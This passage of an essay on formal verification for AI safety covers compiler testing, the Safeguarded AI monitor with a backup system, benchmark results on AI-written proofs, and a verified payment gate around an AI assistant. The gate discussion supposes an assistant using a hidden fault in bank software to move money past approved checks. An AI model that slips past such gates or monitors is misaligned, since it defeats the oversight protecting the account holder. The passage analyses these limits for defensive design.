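Defenders of proof can cite the same study, because it is useful to know where there are no bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) give a stronger example in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate code into a form that a computer can run, and reported more than 325 bugs. They tested the latest version of CompCert, whose central parts have been proved correct, for about six years of processor time and found no program that it translated wrongly. Ordinary compilers had failed in exactly the parts that were proved correct in CompCert.

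Writing a proof also requires listing its assumptions. After Spectre, engineers knew which assumption had failed and could begin to include timing in their descriptions of the hardware. A world model can also account for some unknowns, for instance by covering every delay up to a second instead of assuming a particular one. Dalrymple's plan for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme, adds a monitor that compares events with the world model and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two differ. This helps only if the difference becomes visible before the harm is done, and in the finance test the first visible difference might be the missing money.

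Proofs have become much easier to produce. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, and on 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, so the 2025 figures probably understate what current models can do. As with OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, people don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, but they still have to check the statement it proves.

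Proving something directly about a neural network is much harder. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower limits on how often tiny transformers pick the largest number from a short list. They found that shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the network worked. Nobody can yet use their method to prove that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters will respect a spending limit, so the more practical proposals put a simple verified gate around the model.

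Such a gate stops unpredicted and unconceived strategies equally well, as long as they have to pass through it. It stops an unrecognisable strategy only if the fact the strategy depends on is in the world model or makes no difference to the proof. The hidden fault in the bank's software meets neither condition, because it could move money after the gate had approved six harmless payments. The company could move the boundary further out by keeping only 20,000 dollars in the account the assistant uses. Then no trick with the payments could lose more than that, provided the bank's software never lets the account go overdrawn.
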